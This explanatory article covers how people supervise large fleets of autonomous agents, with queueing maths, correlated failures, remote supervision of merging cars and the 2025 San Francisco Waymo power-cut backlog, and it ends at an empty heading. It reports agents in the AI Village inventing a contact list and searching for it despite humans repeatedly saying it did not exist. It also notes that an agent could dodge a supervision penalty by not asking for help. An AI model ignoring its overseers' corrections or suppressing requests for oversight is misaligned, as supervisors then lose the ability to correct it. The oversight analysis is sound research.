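# Human Supervision of Large Fleets of Autonomous Agents, and the Problem of Correlated Failures

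## What it means to supervise a fleet, and when failures are correlated

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a task through many actions without a person directing each one, such as a driverless taxi or a program built on a language model that reads a company's code, edits files and runs commands until it fixes a bug. A fleet is all the agents that one organisation runs and supervises together. A supervisor is a person who can inspect, correct or stop those agents.

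Fleets have many more agents than supervisors, and the savings from automation depend on that imbalance. If agents rarely need help, and need it at unrelated times, one shared group of supervisors can serve the whole fleet, because only a few agents need attention at once. This is called pooling, and some argue that it makes the imbalance easier to manage as a fleet grows. The main objection is that agents often need help at the same time. One company's driverless cars run the same software on the same streets, and ten thousand copies of a language model have the same blind spots.

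Suppose an organisation has 10,000 agents and 40 supervisors on duty, or 250 agents per supervisor. It sets every agent's permissions and can stop any of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this "singular governance". It is the mildest of the study's three settings, since no rival or stranger controls any part of the system. The study defines oversight as seeing enough of the agents' activity for the responsible people to interpret it and step in. With 250 agents each, supervisors have roughly four ways to do that.

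### Four forms of supervision

Supervisors could approve each action before it happens. But if each supervisor has 250 agents and every agent takes one action a minute, the supervisor must make about four decisions a second, which nobody can do. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, says that detailed supervision may be feasible for one agent but not for hundreds. Approval also becomes unreliable well before the number of decisions becomes unmanageable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a person working with even a single agent has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging safety and foreseeing consequences. Reid and colleagues describe how approval becomes a reflex with repetition, which can continue for a long time before any visible failure gets through. A log of human approvals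 is therefore weak evidence that anyone reviewed the actions. As a better test, they recommend inserting known errors among the actions and counting how many the reviewers catch.

A second possibility is for the supervisor to let the agents work and respond when an agent, or a rule applied to it, sends a request. Whoever writes the rule has to weigh the delay and attention each interruption takes against the risk of an irreversible mistake in each decision left to the agent, a trade-off Foster describes. Requests also form a queue. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, compares the expected wait with the time during which someone can still undo the action, and blocks the action if no operator can answer soon enough.

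This form of supervision is weakest when an agent fails without requesting help. If low confidence triggers the request, an agent that is wrong but confident won't make one. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), which describes layers of AI reviewers that pass selected medical cases to clinicians, reports that agent confidence was often *higher* when the system called for a human. When the system called a clinician despite confidence above 0.90, it had mostly rated the case as high or critical risk. A rule based on risk therefore catches cases that a rule based on low confidence would miss.

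Supervisors can also audit a random sample of records after the agents have acted. This is too late to stop the recorded actions, but the sample need not grow with the fleet. If supervisors read 500 records a day, the chance that they miss a fault affecting 1% of records on a given day is less than 1% (0.99^500), whether the fleet produces fifty thousand records that day or five million. However, they will miss a fault that affects one record in ten thousand about 95% of the time.

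In the last form of supervision, automated monitors, often language models themselves, watch the agents and pass suspicious cases to a person. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with such a monitor at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The experiment followed 647 customer service workers in August 2024. Of these, 302 supervised an agent that handled standardised chats while they continued to answer the harder chats themselves. Because the workers had limited attention, Alibaba added algorithms that flagged the agent's chats at risk of going wrong. Workers could also step in on their own judgment.

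Chats got shorter, and customers came back with the same problem about as often as before, but ratings for the agent's chats fell substantially. When the algorithm flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability, the worker who took over preserved the quality of service. When it flagged an angry customer, the handover worked much less well. The customer's frustration had already built up, and the workers sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. The system was an early one that could handle less than a tenth of the chat volume, so the size of these effects shouldn't be generalized to other fleets. But other fleets probably do share the timing problem, since a monitor can pass the right case to the right person too late for them to do much about it.

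*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also objects more generally that monitors detect problems without preventing them, and that an AI agent used as a monitor is open to the same risks as the agents it watches.

Most organisations will want a mixture of automated policy and human review. Reid and colleagues suggest that automated policy handle reversible, low-risk actions and that people review irreversible, novel or costly ones.

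### Three meanings of "easier with scale"

Some researchers doubt that scale makes supervision easier. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring will be effective for agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's work may be impossible to roll back once it has acted irreversibly, and that the cost of proper oversight can cancel out the advantage of using autonomous agents. These objections partly contradict the argument from pooling, but some of the disagreement comes from the word "easier", which can mean at least three things.

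A larger fleet can have fewer supervisors per agent. If an organisation grows from 1,000 agents and 10 supervisors to 10,000 agents and 40 supervisors, the number of agents each supervisor covers rises from 100 to 250. Pooling supervisors can make this possible, and one can calculate how many a given fleet needs.

It can mean fewer supervisors in total. By that measure the organisation has done worse, going from 10 supervisors to 40. The total depends on the offered load, which is the average number of supervisors who would be busy if they handled every request immediately. It equals the rate of requests multiplied by the average time it takes to handle one. With ten times as many agents, that load falls only if each agent needs less than a tenth of the supervisors' time it needed before. This requires better agents, because pooling doesn't reduce the time each one needs.

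"Safer" can also mean a lower chance of catastrophe. If a single agent can cause the catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per period, the risk rises from about 0.1% to about 1% as the fleet grows from 1,000 to 10,000 agents. If the catastrophe requires many agents to fail at once, a larger fleet can be much safer, but only because the agents are assumed to fail independently. Under that assumption, if each agent has a 1% chance of failing in a given period, the chance that more than 2% of the fleet fails in the same period is one or two in a thousand for 1,000 agents and negligible for 10,000.

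Success in one sense can even work against success in another. If some event stops every agent at once, each supervisor in the small organisation has 100 stranded agents to deal with, and each supervisor in the large one has 250. A higher ratio of agents to supervisors looks efficient on an ordinary day, but it gives each supervisor a longer queue when all the agents fail together. An argument for fewer supervisors per agent therefore does not settle the total or the chance of catastrophe.

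### Independence, correlation and the effective number

Two failures are independent if learning about one tells you nothing about the other. In symbols, if each agent fails with probability p in a period, two independent agents both fail with probability p². Correlated failures occur together more often than that. The correlation ρ (rho) measures the excess on a scale where 0 means no linear relation, which for yes-or-no events is the same as independence between the two, and 1 means that the two agents always fail or survive together:

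P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1−p)

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.01, two given agents both fail in about two of every ten thousand periods instead of one. If one agent has failed, the chance that another has failed rises from 1% to 2%. The correlation between two agents is weak, and few people would notice it.

In a fleet of 10,000 it dominates everything. Let S be the number of agents that fail in a period, and assume for simplicity that all agents have the same p and all pairs the same ρ. The average of S is Np whatever ρ may be. To get the variance, which measures how widely S swings around its average, one adds up a term p(1−p) for each of the N agents and a term ρp(1−p) for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs:

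Var(S) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

There are 10,000 agents but almost 100 million ordered pairs of agents. With ρ = 0, the variance in the number of failures is 99 and the standard deviation is about 10, so between 80 and 120 agents fail in most periods. With ρ = 0.01, the agents still contribute 99 to the variance, but the pairs add about 9,900, which raises the standard deviation to about 100. The average is still 100 failures, but three standard deviations above it is now 400 failures instead of 130.

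Another way to express the same thing is to ask how many independent agents would show as much fluctuation in the *share* that fails. This is the effective number:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

Survey statisticians use the same correction for respondents who resemble one another, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for repeated answers from a language model. With ρ = 0.01, the effective number is 91 for a fleet of 1,000 agents and only 99 for a fleet of 10,000. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, here 100, however large N becomes, a ceiling that *RoPoLL* (2026) calls a saturation law. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the ceiling at about 2.6 for a panel of language models that grade text. The effective number describes how much the fleet's failure rate varies, not how much work the fleet does. The failure rate of 10,000 agents is about as variable as that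 of 99 independent agents, and adding more agents of the same kind will not steady it. If failures were independent, the swing in the failing share would shrink as the fleet grew, to about a tenth of a percentage point at 10,000 agents, but with ρ = 0.01 it levels off at about one percentage point.

### What the correlation leaves open

An organisation can't use p and ρ alone to predict how bad its worst day will be. The table compares four fleets of 10,000 agents, all with p = 1%. The last three also have the same ρ.

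| Fleet | ρ | Ordinary periods | Worst period in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 0 | about 100 fail | about 140 fail |
| Good and bad periods, equally common | 0.01 | almost none fail, or about 200 | about 250 |
| A failure rate that varies smoothly (a beta distribution) | 0.01 | often fewer than 70, sometimes several hundred | about 900 |
| Rare total failure | 0.01 | about 99 | all 10,000 |

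In the last fleet, all agents fail together with probability q in each period, and otherwise each fails independently with probability r. To match the average, q + (1−q)r must equal 0.01. To match the correlation, two given agents must both fail with probability q + (1−q)r² = 0.000199. Solving these gives q ≈ 0.0001 and r ≈ 0.0099. So a fleet that fails as a whole in about one period in ten thousand has the same p and ρ as a fleet whose worst periods are merely busy.

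The danger in the last row is hard to detect from inside the organisation. If a period is a day, the total failure comes about once in 27 years, so an organisation that keeps careful records for three years has a 90% chance of never seeing it. Its records will then show about 99 failures a day with a standard deviation of 10, and its statistician will report that the agents fail independently. A random audit of those records will not help either, because the total failure has not happened yet.

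Banks have the same difficulty with loans. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, worked out every possible pattern of joint default for a group of interchangeable borrowers with a given default probability p and correlation ρ. For 100 borrowers, with p = 1.7% and ρ = 1/6, the number of defaults that the bank has a 99% chance of not exceeding can be anywhere from 2 to 55, depending on the pattern. A standard model based on the beta distribution gives 29. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) explains that p and ρ matter most away from the extreme percentile. The extreme percentile itself depends on how the shared condition behind the defaults behaves at its own extreme, which p and ρ don't capture. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) notes that joint defaults are usually too scarce to estimate the dependence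 well, and that a common family of models tends to understate the tail.

The supervisor of a fleet is arguably worse off than the bank, which can at least study decades of past recessions. If supervisors can't rule out a joint failure from the records, they have to ask what could cause one.

### Four sources of correlation

Agents that run on the same model share its blind spots, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. Agents in the same environment are exposed to the same power cut, storm or broken web service at the same time. A defect in an update reaches every agent that receives it, even those that had been reliable until then. Agents that exchange messages or share files can also pass on errors, so one failure causes another.

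A shared model can also mislead supervisors. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) observes that when every agent confidently makes the same mistake, the result looks like agreement, which people take as a good sign.

Failures can spread through contact between agents even when they run on different models. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in a common digital space. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with a matching name, and from then on every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents, running on a mix of models, spent four days looking for the list. Humans repeatedly told them it did not exist, but they kept searching until a person intervened.

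## The argument for easier supervision: remote supervisors for merging cars

In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) argued in detail that supervision gets easier as a fleet grows. They asked whether driverless cars could operate without one full-time human each if remote supervisors took over only at dangerous moments. They studied highway merging, which is hard for driverless cars, and calculated how many supervisors a fleet of merging cars would need. In a 2023 journal version, they extended the model from a single circular road to a whole network.

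Supervision gets easier in this model for two separate reasons. One is pooling, which would work for any fleet whose requests are rare and independent, whether the agents drive cars or write software. The other is cooperation, because cars that make room for one another send fewer requests. Cooperation only works if the agents can prevent one another's difficulties, as cars on the same road can.

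### When a merging car gets a supervisor

A car on a ramp can collide with a highway vehicle only if both can get to the merge point. The rule for requesting a supervisor therefore starts with the farthest that a vehicle could travel in the next T seconds if it accelerated as hard as possible:

d = vT + ½aT²

Here v is the vehicle's speed and a its maximum acceleration. Suppose T is five seconds and every vehicle can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. In that time, a car on the ramp doing 15 metres per second could travel up to 100 metres, and a car on the highway doing 25 metres per second could travel up to 150. The system checks whether the ramp car is within 100 metres of the merge point and whether any highway vehicle is within 150 metres of it. If both conditions hold, the ramp car gets a supervisor until the merge is over. Otherwise, the ramp car can't collide with a highway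 vehicle at the merge point in the next five seconds, so it continues without a supervisor.

T has to be long enough for a person to take control, and Hickert and colleagues used five to eight seconds. A longer T gives the supervisor more time but also produces more requests. Raising T from five seconds to eight increases the highway car's reach from 150 metres to 264.

The rule is deliberately cautious. Drivers rarely accelerate as hard as they can, so supervisors will oversee many merges that would have gone fine without them. The rule still saves a lot of time compared with constant supervision. In a simulation with 18 human-driven cars on a ring road of about 1,200 metres and 200 more merging every hour, a supervisor was active less than a fifth of the time in favourable cases.

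Rules based on an agent's confidence can fail when the agent is wrongly confident. This rule avoids that weakness because the request for a supervisor depends on speeds and distances, so a car that has badly misjudged a gap in the traffic still gets one. But the supervisor is a human driver who can still crash, so this arrangement can make merges at most roughly as safe as human driving.

### How many supervisors a shared pool needs

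Suppose that requests arrive as a Poisson process, meaning that their average rate λ is constant and one request makes another neither more nor less likely. If each ramp produces an independent Poisson stream, the combined stream is also Poisson, and its rate is the sum of the ramps' rates. One shared team can then serve every ramp, and the number of ramps matters only through the total rate.

If each supervisor finishes requests at an average rate μ, the average handling time is 1/μ and the offered load is a = λ/μ. For example, 4,000 requests an hour at 30 seconds each give an offered load of about 33.

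A merging car can't wait on the ramp for the next free supervisor. If everyone is busy, it merges unsupervised. Telephone engineers had the same problem with callers who found every line engaged, and Hickert and colleagues use the formula that the engineers worked out. With i supervisors busy, new requests push the number up at rate λ. With i + 1 busy, completed requests bring it down at rate (i + 1)μ. In the long run these two flows must balance, so having i + 1 busy is a/(i + 1) times as likely as having i busy. Starting from zero and multiplying up, the chance that i supervisors are busy is proportional to aⁱ/i!. A request goes unserved if it arrives when all k are busy, and the share of requests that do so is

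P = (aᵏ/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

If 100 agents each need a person 1% of the time, the offered load is 1. With four supervisors, the numerator of the loss formula is 1/24 and the denominator is about 2.71, so 1.5% of requests go unserved. With five supervisors, 0.3% go unserved. If at most 1% may go unserved, this fleet needs five supervisors, though on average only one of them is busy.

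The table repeats the calculation for larger fleets. The last column shows the result for the same team if agents need 20% more help than expected.

| Agents | Supervisors | Agents per supervisor | Time each supervisor is busy | Unserved if load is 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 20% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 56 | 55% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 117 | 85 | 85% | 8.5% |

A hundred times as many agents need only about 23 times as many supervisors. The number of busy supervisors fluctuates around the offered load, a, with a standard deviation of about √a. When the load grows from 1 to 100, the standard deviation grows only from 1 to 10, so a large team needs proportionally fewer spare people. Ten separate teams with 100 agents each would need 50 supervisors in total, while one pooled team would need 18. Pooling saves more supervisors when the standard is stricter. If only one request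 in a million may go unserved, the ten separate teams would need 100 supervisors and the pooled team would need 29.

Pooling can't raise the ratio above 100 agents per supervisor, however large the fleet, because each agent still needs 1% of a supervisor's time. The number of supervisors therefore grows with the fleet.

The last column shows that the organisation gives up some protection against forecasting errors. Supervisors in the large team are busy most of the time, so a modest error in the forecast load takes the team well past its 1% limit, but hardly affects the small team. The saving comes from removing the slack that would otherwise absorb such an error.

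#### A condition the formula doesn't need

Hickert and colleagues state the theorem with the condition λ < μ, which they mistakenly say is necessary for a valid steady state. That condition applies when requests wait in line for one supervisor. If they arrive faster than that supervisor can handle them, the line grows forever. With k supervisors and a waiting line, the condition is λ < kμ. In a loss system no request waits, so the number of busy supervisors always lies between 0 and k, and the probabilities settle to a steady state at any load. If the load is very high, most requests go unserved.

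The condition λ < μ would also exclude the cases of interest, because it means that the offered load is below one and a single supervisor would have time for all the work. In the network model, with 10,000 vehicles an hour, a 40% chance that a merge needs supervision and 30 seconds per supervised merge, the load is about 33 when every car is autonomous. The formula still works at that load, so the result holds and readers can ignore the condition.

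The theorem also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short merges and a few long ones. This doesn't matter either, because handling times affect the share of requests lost only through their average.

#### When an agent can wait

Unlike a merging car, a software agent can usually pause safely for a minute while it waits for permission. Call centres use a second formula, Erlang C, for callers who wait, and *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites it as a way to estimate how many remote operators a driverless fleet needs.

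For the fleet of 10,000 agents and 117 supervisors, Erlang C predicts that about 6% of requests would have to wait. Their average wait would be a seventeenth of the handling time, or 18 seconds if a request takes five minutes to handle. Pooling therefore works even better for agents than for cars, as long as the agents can pause without harm and their requests remain independent.

### How cooperation reduces the number of requests

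Treating the highway as a ring 1,500 metres long helps show what cooperation adds. If an ordinary car is at a random position and could travel 150 metres in the next five seconds, it has a 10% chance of being within reach of the merge point, because 150 metres is a tenth of the ring. Hickert and colleagues call this fraction d and add it up over all the cars on the ring. The sum is at least as large as the chance that one or more cars are within reach, and it is usually larger because several cars can be within reach at once.

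A connected car broadcasts where it is about to be, so the system no longer has to assume that the car might accelerate as hard as possible. The stretch of road the car might occupy shrinks from 150 metres to roughly the car's length. Connected cars therefore cause far fewer requests for supervision, even though they do nothing else to help.

A cooperative car also makes room. If it is the closest vehicle to the merge point, it can slow down or even stop to let the ramp car in, and it holds back the human drivers behind it. Now a human-driven car causes a request only if it is within reach and no cooperative car is in the way. Suppose that S cooperative cars are at random positions on the ring and that a human driver is at distance h from the merge point, measured as a share of the ring. Each cooperative car has a chance of 1 − h of being farther away than the human driver, so all of them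 are farther away with probability (1 − h)^S. Adding this up over every position within reach gives the second theorem:

P(a given human-driven car causes a request) = [1 − (1 − d)^(S+1)] / (S + 1)

With d = 0.1 and five cooperative cars (S = 5), the probability is 0.078 instead of 0.1, a 22% reduction. With 15 cooperative cars, it is 0.051. The benefit is much smaller if human drivers have a short reach compared with the gaps between cars. With d = 0.01 and five cooperative cars, the reduction is only about 2.5%, because there is rarely a cooperative car in the short stretch between the human driver and the merge point.

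These figures are for cars that are spread out evenly. But human drivers will often bunch up behind a cooperative car that has slowed down, so that car holds back more of them at once. Under one such pattern, again with d = 0.1, Hickert and colleagues find a reduction of about 44% with five cooperative cars and about 68% with 15.

They also trained cars to cooperate instead of programming them to. Each trained car received a reward that depended on its speed and a penalty for every moment the merging car's supervisor was active. On a 3,200-metre ring with 32 vehicles, between one and five trained cars reduced supervision by double-digit percentages compared with the same number of merely connected cars. A trained car can prevent a request for supervision only by changing how it drives, because requests depend on where the vehicles are. Such a penalty would normally be risky, since the easiest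 way for an agent to avoid it would be not to send the request.

#### Results for a traffic network

The network model combines the two effects. In it, 10,000 vehicles an hour enter from the ramps, and a supervisor spends 15, 30 or 60 seconds on each merge. Hickert and colleagues vary the share of vehicles that are autonomous.

With unconnected cars, more autonomous cars make more requests and need more supervisors in total. If a merge takes 30 seconds and has a 40% chance of needing supervision, and 1% of requests may go unserved, the loss formula gives 9 supervisors when a tenth of the vehicles are autonomous, 26 when half are, and 45 when all are. Ten times as many autonomous cars need only five times as many supervisors, entirely because of pooling. The number of supervisors also depends heavily on handling time. At full adoption, the fleet needs 26 supervisors if a merge takes 15 seconds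 and 82 if it takes 60.

With connected cars, the number of requests is instead roughly proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the share of vehicles that are autonomous. A larger α puts more cars on the ramps that might need a supervisor, but leaves fewer human drivers on the highway to endanger them. Requests therefore peak when α is one half. This fits the simulations, in which a fixed team of 45 supervisors copes worst when human and autonomous vehicles are about equally common.

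With cooperative cars, the total number of supervisors needed peaks earlier in adoption and then tends to fall as adoption grows. Hickert and colleagues leave the earlier peak as an open question, but the second theorem suggests that it occurs because each additional cooperative car also makes each remaining human driver less likely to cause a request. This fall in the total is the strongest sense in which supervision could become easier. It happens because each agent needs less help, and Hickert and colleagues write that "preventing the need for supervision is more powerful than having more supervisors."

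The best-known figure, from MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles*, is that one supervisor for every 47 autonomous cars could cover 99.9999% of merges if 30% of cars are autonomous and cooperate. Without cooperation, coverage falls below 99%.

### What happened with real traffic data

The 2021 simulations used invented traffic on a ring. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) used road-sensor data to reconstruct interstate traffic in three Californian counties on Wednesday, 1 August 2018. It simulated 1,097 merge points second by second and counted how many cars would have needed a supervisor at the same moment. The table shows the day's highest count for Los Angeles County.

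| Share of vehicles that are autonomous | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most autonomous cars on the road at once | 5,067 | 10,181 | 15,329 |
| Supervisors if every merge gets one | 38 | 60 | 82 |
| Supervisors, unconnected cars | 32 | 48 | 67 |
| Supervisors, connected cars | 29 | 41 | 49 |
| Supervisors, cooperative cars | 25 | 36 | 38 |

Even with cooperative cars, the total number of supervisors rises with adoption. In Orange County it also rose, from 24 to 30 to 37. In San Bernardino County it went from 20 to 33, then fell slightly to 30, although connected cars that didn't cooperate needed only 27 supervisors at 50% adoption. These are single peaks from one simulated day, and a difference of two or three supervisors could be chance. Still, they give little support to the idea that a growing fleet needs fewer supervisors in total, at least up to 75% adoption. One likely reason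 is that the cooperative cars in this study only move to the next lane when there is space, whereas in the theorem they can also stop and hold up everyone behind them.

The number of cars per supervisor rises with adoption. Dividing the peak number of cooperative cars in Los Angeles by the peak number of supervisors gives about 200 at 25% adoption and about 400 at 75%. Average speeds fell by at most about 3%, so the higher ratio didn't come from cars blocking traffic.

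Hickert and colleagues report that cooperative cars reduce the number of supervisors by more than 99% compared with one person per car. In the table, at 25% adoption, supervising only the merges instead of whole journeys reduces the number from 5,067 to 38. The reachability rule reduces it from 38 to 32, and connection and cooperation reduce it from 32 to 25. Almost all of the saving therefore depends on the assumption that the cars drive safely on their own between merges. Cooperation contributes much less, though it matters more at 75% adoption, where it and connection reduce the number from 67 to 38.

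Cooperation has a larger effect on reliability than on the size of the team. With the same number of supervisors, unconnected cars in the 2024 study had a share of unserved requests that was on average 3.67 orders of magnitude higher than that of cooperative cars. In a loss system with a low error rate, a fairly small cut in the load removes most of the moments when every supervisor is busy. The study also found that one team for all three counties needed fewer people than separate county teams, and the reduction grew as the required reliability rose, as in the pooling calculation above.

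### The older estimate: robots per operator

Robotics researchers have long used a simpler calculation, called fan-out, to estimate how many robots one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it in 2003, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives it as

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

where NT, neglect time, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and IT, interaction time, is how long the operator needs for each interaction. A robot that can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of ten. Experiments gave figures of about this size. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts a study by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of additional robots levelled off at about eight, though the number probably depends heavily on the task.

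Fan-out is calculated from averages and assumes that the operator can go straight from one robot to the next with no gaps or overlaps. If the ten robots in the example request help at random times and can't wait, one operator will miss half of their requests. This follows from the loss formula, which gives P = 1/2 for a single supervisor with an offered load of 1.

Hickert and colleagues include an estimate of this older kind alongside their theorem. A highway trip of 15 miles at 50 miles an hour takes 18 minutes. If a supervisor needs one minute for the merge, one person could in principle cover 18 cars. Allowing for slower speeds and for driving away from highways, they get up to 66. They say this requires tasks to follow one another "without gaps or delays", so it is a ceiling on the ratio. A single supervisor with 18 such cars would miss half the merges.

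Researchers still use fan-out to plan experiments. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds, and manual control took about 38 seconds, including five to understand the situation. *FleetScape* used the resulting estimate to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) has a similar estimate for ten robots that learn manual tasks and share one operator. The operator would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but the paper warns that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times." At 30.8%, if the robots failed at unrelated times, roughly a quarter of alerts would come while the operator was helping another robot.

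### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the supervisor is effective immediately, traffic flows freely, connections work, the trigger doesn't rely on the agent's judgment, and requests arrive independently of one another.

A person who receives a request has a few seconds to understand an unfamiliar scene at highway speed. The 2024 study supports its five-second horizon with a review of 129 experiments, in which more than 80% of the average takeover times were under five seconds. It also reports that Cruise, a robotaxi company, answered 98% of its remote assistance sessions in San Francisco within three seconds. These figures don't quite settle whether five seconds is enough. The takeover times are averages, so some people took longer, and the experiments tested drivers taking back control of a car rather than remote staff who switch between cars. Remote staff who have answered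 a session also may not yet have control. MIT News describes remote supervision at highway speed as hypothetical.

Pooling also makes the supervisor's task harder. In the team of 117, each supervisor is busy 85% of the time, so the next request comes, on average, about five seconds after a 30-second merge ends. In the team of five, the average gap is two minutes. If people need 15 seconds to recover after each merge, the load rises by half and the team of 117 has to grow to 170. Hickert and colleagues leave breaks and recovery time to future work. The same people can't be expected to monitor the rest of the fleet either. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) separates the two jobs because understanding a vehicle's situation takes mental effort. A fleet manager looks for abnormalities, and remote operators each help one vehicle at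 a time.

The theorem places cars at random around the ring, which is a reasonable assumption when traffic flows freely. Hickert and colleagues exclude roads where congestion regularly builds up around the merge point. They also acknowledge that a car waiting for a gap will spend much of its time at the end of the ramp, where it is most likely to need a supervisor. Leaving out both effects makes the estimated load too low in heavy traffic, when unserved merges are also likely to be most dangerous.

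Supervisors need network connections to see and steer the cars, and the cars need them to tell one another where they are going. If the network fails, the whole fleet can lose the benefits of cooperation at once, and the system again has to assume the worst about each car. With 75% adoption in Los Angeles, the number of supervisors needed at the peak would rise from 38 to 67, just when some supervisors might have lost their own connections.

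The assumption that a system can tell when to request a supervisor carries over least well to other agents. A merge point has a known location, and a system can calculate from speeds and distances whether danger is possible. But it must first detect the other vehicles, and an undetected car produces no request. Much of what goes wrong on ordinary roads cannot be anticipated this way. *FleetAgent* (2026) tries to predict from vehicles' short messages which ones will need an operator, but a prediction can miss cases that a cautious geometric rule would catch. Software agents have no merge points, and many of their errors never lead to a request.

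The remaining assumption is that requests are independent. Even in the Californian data, they don't arrive at a constant rate. With cooperative cars at 25% adoption, Los Angeles needed 7 supervisors on average over the day and 25 at the peak. If requests had arrived independently at a constant rate, 25 supervisors would have been busy at once for about one second every hundred days. Requests are correlated because the cars share the same busy hours. This correlation is manageable, because an organisation knows roughly when the busy hours are and can put more people on duty. The 2024 study accounts for it by calculating reliability from the request rate in the busiest hour.

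Correlation that nobody can predict does much more damage. Suppose the 10,000 agents still need help 1% of the time on average, but go through the good and bad periods described in the previous section, so that either almost none or about 200 need help at once. The 117 supervisors then have almost nothing to do half the time and leave more than 40% of requests unserved the other half. Since nearly all requests come in the bad periods, the overall share unserved is also more than 40%, rather than the 1% that the organisation planned for. A sudden surge from a single cause, such as the power cut that stranded driverless cars in San Francisco in December 2025, can be far worse.

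## A surge of requests: the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had roughly 1,000 driverless cars there. A Waymo car can treat a dark intersection as a four-way stop and cross it without help, but it sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff first. That evening so many cars requested confirmation that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in intersections and traffic lanes.

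### How the backlog built up

The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to the utility's account in Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble with unlit traffic signals in the first hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began returning some cars to depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and responses took longer. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., told its cars to park or return to the depots, and resumed most service the next day.

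The city recorded trouble both before and after that hour. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car in the way. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another kept a fire engine from a fire in Chinatown. The agency counted 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

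Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars.

Waymo attributes the problem to too many requests. Its blog post from the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and a backlog. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that a day before that post, a company spokesperson had also cited the outage's effect on "local connectivity" as a cause.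 Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out cellular networks and that several experts suspected the cars had lost contact with remote staff. Waymo's later filing mentions only the volume of requests.

Both could be true, though they would have needed different remedies. More staff can clear a backlog but can't answer requests that never reach them.

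The volume of requests alone may not fully explain the backlog. Suppose that all 7,000 crossings needed confirmation, that half of them fell in the worst hour, and that each confirmation took 30 seconds. That work would have kept about 29 people busy on average during that hour. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide in February 2026, and *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the company says a typical interaction lasts only seconds. Staffing may have been lower in December, and many of those people would have been helping cars in other cities. But a backlog that left cars waiting for minutes suggests that something else went wrong too, such as slower handling of each request, repeated requests from the same cars, or poor connections. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to determine the cause.

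### Why this was a failure of supervision

The driving software did fairly well if each car is judged separately. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, which Waymo denies, more than three-quarters of the crossings at those signals would have involved no long stop. But the cars that did stop needed help from the same people during the same few hours.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the incident was an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't assist so many cars at once. He said the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He also thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems.

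A request for help normally shows that supervision is working, because the agent has recognised its uncertainty and left the decision to a person. During the power cut, each car followed a cautious rule that caused harm once nobody was free to answer. Pausing in an intersection keeps a car from making a bad decision, but it also blocks the traffic behind it.

Emergency services can call a Waymo hotline when one of its cars is in the way, but this backup channel filled up as well. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The same power cut overloaded both Waymo's remote staff and its hotline, which the company may have regarded as two layers of protection.

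### The arithmetic of a surge

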